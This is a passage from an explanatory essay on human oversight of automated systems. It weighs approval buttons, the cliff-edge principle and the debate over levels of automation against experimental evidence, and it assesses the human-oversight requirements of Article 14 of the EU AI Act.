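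Some measures may reduce the loss in performance when automation fails without giving up the gain in routine use. Wickens describes experiments with 48 people who had air traffic control experience, in which a display of aircraft altitudes greatly reduced the harm when a previously perfect aid first gave bad advice. Regular practice at manual control could preserve people's ability to do the task themselves. Changing the level of automation over time could build some of that practice into ordinary work.

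### What an approval button does

An easy way to keep a doctor formally in charge is to have the program wait for approval. This may not satisfy either recommendation, although it appears to satisfy both because the doctor takes part in every decision and nothing happens without a deliberate action.

Kaber and Endsley count both watching for a critical event and accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop work. A doctor who only presses a button to accept or reject a treatment also gets almost no practice at carrying one out.

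In both recovery experiments used to support the critical boundary, the aid that seemed to leave students worse at manual work required their approval for every repair. The evidence from each experiment is weak, but it does not suggest that requiring approval prevents this harm.

Approval can still catch wrong advice, but whether it is worth the time depends on how often it does. Suppose the treatment program is wrong in 1 percent of cases, each uncorrected error wastes 300 minutes, and approval takes the doctor 30 seconds. A doctor who catches half of the errors saves an average of 1.5 minutes per case, three times as long as the approval takes, but one who catches a tenth of them saves only 0.3 minutes, which is less than the approval takes. To break even, the doctor must catch one error in six, or more if the doctor also rejects some correct advice.

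A hospital could raise that share by asking doctors to record their own choice before the program shows its recommendation. Doctors could then compare the two, and they would practise choosing. This removes much of the time saving for which the hospital bought the program, so it might make sense to do it only for a random sample of cases. The sample would also let the hospital estimate how often its doctors and the program disagree.

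### When there should be no human backup

If people catch few errors and recover badly, designers can either give them more of the task or stop relying on them. Young and Stanton argue for a "cliff-edge" principle, under which a person should stay in control until automation can do the whole task with perfect reliability, and engineers should skip the levels in between. They think nearly complete automation is the most dangerous kind, because people come to rely on it and are then unprepared for the cases it can't handle.

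The principle applies to each task separately. A car's stability control can run without the driver because it responds faster than any driver could, and some fast jets can't fly without a computer. Young and Stanton accept such automation as long as it does all of a small task. They object to automation that does most of a task that needs conscious attention, such as steering, and leaves the rest to a person.

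Young and Stanton also consider the objection that imperfect automation might still save lives, because human drivers are imperfect too. They cite modelling by Kalra and Groves in which automated cars only slightly safer than people save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Young and Stanton's answer is to use the same technology to inform drivers. For instance, instead of controlling the speed, adaptive cruise control could use its sensors to warn a driver who gets too close to the car ahead. This would keep drivers involved, but they might ignore the warnings or take more risks because of them. The argument alone doesn't establish whether the warnings would prevent as many crashes as the automation.

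The cliff-edge principle is also stricter than the expected-cost rule. Kaber and Endsley are counted among its supporters, yet they recommend the levels it would skip. In the box game, action support improved routine output and left students ready to take over, so partial automation does not always cause problems. Even an imperfect machine works better alone if it does less harm that way than with a person in reserve, counting the errors the person would catch, the correct actions the person would wrongly override, and the cost of keeping someone there.

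Full automation without a human backup is most attractive when events move too fast for anyone to respond, when a failure causes only a delay because the machine can stop safely by itself, as a lift can between floors, or when tests have found that people make the combined result worse. Even then, designers can limit the automation to the cases it handles well, as in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment.

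When researchers tested "full automation" in the experiments on recovery, they made it fail and had a person take over. Their results are evidence against full automation with a human backup, but have little bearing on how well a machine designed to need no backup would perform.

### Do levels of automation help designers at all?

All this advice assumes that a designer can describe the options as levels or stages and predict how each will affect people. In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on whether that is true. David Kaber, who had helped create the ten-level taxonomy, wrote the lead article, and other researchers replied.

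Kaber also had doubts about levels of automation. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports criticisms of them, including that they don't identify who is responsible for the outcome and don't address the right design question. Kaber accepted that experiments had produced inconsistent results, but wanted to repair the approach by describing each level in more detail, including how people respond to it in normal and abnormal conditions. Kaber's version of SAE's Level 3, for example, gives the driver a larger part in navigation, monitoring and intervention than the official definition does.

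Jamieson and Skraaning replied that researchers should consider abandoning levels of automation. More detailed models would need large amounts of data on human performance, and Price had predicted in a 1985 review that such data would probably never exist. They saw no reason to expect a finer version of the same idea to predict better. They also rejected the argument that designers should keep using levels until something better comes along, because a model that predicts badly can mislead people who design dangerous systems.

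Their best evidence comes from several airlines whose written policies ranked cockpit automation as a simple series of levels. After using these policies, the airlines concluded that no such series existed, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently. The airlines then let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation.

Jamieson and Skraaning's second example comes from oil drilling. At a 2014 workshop, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. This is weak evidence. The airlines' experience is stronger evidence because they had tried to work with levels, but it concerns instructions for pilots. It shows that a single ranking describes a cockpit badly, as the box game would lead us to expect, but it doesn't test whether automating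 a particular function makes recovery worse.

They also pointed to questions that research on levels of automation doesn't answer. The designers of a highly automated nuclear plant need to know whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that coordinates the others, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it. These choices don't change the level of automation much, but they could affect whether the crew notices a failure.

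In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the approach and argued that researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others. The simplification is the degree of automation. Kaber considered the elaboration necessary because people's responses can change abruptly from one level to the next. The critical boundary would be one such change.

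Other contributors took positions in between. Endsley kept levels of automation as one factor in a broader model that also includes display design. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies autonomous vehicles, saw no use for the levels beyond classifying systems. Thomas Sheridan, who had published the original ten-step scale with Verplank, doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science, and expected design to remain largely "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

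Much of the disagreement is about what the models are for. Stages and levels are useful as a list of options, because a designer can see from them that a program could stop at a diagnosis or that a doctor could keep the job of giving the drug. They are much weaker at predicting how people will perform. Even if Wickens is right that more automation usually makes recovery worse, a designer can't apply the expected-cost rule without knowing how much worse, and a ranking of levels doesn't contain that information. Jamieson and Skraaning's case is therefore convincing against choosing a system by its level alone, but less convincing as a reason to drop the distinctions, since designers who never mention levels still have to divide the work between people and machines.

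In the 2019 talk, Kaber suggested that designers use levels to sketch possible divisions of work, then turn to other methods to study the task in detail, test prototypes and watch how people adapt to the finished system. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) offer a checklist for AI that needs less specialist knowledge. Its criteria include how variable and uncertain the task is, whether workers need to keep their skills, how serious an error would be, and whether the organisation needs to do the task on a much larger scale. Full automation is a poor choice if people must remain able to do the work, but a need for scale favours more automation because most cases have to go through unchecked. The researchers tried the checklist on three scientific tasks, such as cataloguing museum specimens, but did not test whether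 its recommendations improved performance.

### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, designers of high-risk AI systems will have to ensure that people can oversee the systems effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or urgent medical care.

The requirement has not yet taken effect. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed it by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the eight categories of use listed in the Act's Annex III, but left the human oversight duties unchanged. The deadline for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, also says the Act will take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands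 too much of high-risk systems, and *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* calls the changes mostly cosmetic and says they mainly bought time.

Under Article 14, oversight should match the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is, but a person doesn't have to approve every decision. The article lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The experiments support some parts of the list better than others.

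| What overseers must be able to do | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and watch for malfunctions | Rail signallers who knew the limits planned around them, but people often miss failures that come without a warning |
| Stay aware that they may rely on the output too much | Students whom researchers had told to check an aid still followed its wrong advice, and seeing it fail once helped |
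| Interpret the output correctly | Some students opened every relevant reading and could not say what it had shown |
| Disregard or reverse the output | Pilots could ignore a display, but inaccurate recommendations still harmed their performance |
| Interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button | A button helps only if someone notices the problem |

The Act rightly names over-reliance as a danger, which is unusual for a law. But it asks that people be aware of the tendency, and awareness alone may not protect them much. Oversight requires the power to override or stop a system, but having that power doesn't ensure that anyone will use it in time.

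Article 14 also barely covers what happens after someone stops the system. If an AI that ranks emergency patients goes offline, the nurses have to rank the patients themselves. Another part of the Act requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could take this to mean training nurses to supervise the program, without having them practise ranking patients themselves. The limited evidence on recovery supports asking for that practice as well.

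The most useful word in Article 14 is "effectively", because it describes a testable result. A hospital could mix wrong rankings with right ones, stop the program without an alarm, and remove it after telling the nurses, then measure how well they perform at their normal workload. Article 14 does not prescribe such a test. Without one, a provider can point to a clear display and a stop button, but nobody will know whether the overseers catch half of the errors or only 5% of them.

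Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved, but these experiments don't measure it and the expected-cost rule leaves it out. A person refused a loan may want somebody to answer for the decision, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes alone. Accountability also makes it more important that the overseer is able to find errors. Irons and colleagues cite the principle that people should control the decisions they are held responsible for, and an official who must approve hundreds of recommendations a day may be blamed for errors without having had a fair chance to find them.

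Article 14 is much stricter when AI identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. If each person misses 40 percent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 16 percent will get past both. But both are checking a match proposed by the same software, and if it misleads them in the same way, as many as 40 percent could get past both, the same share as with one person checking alone.
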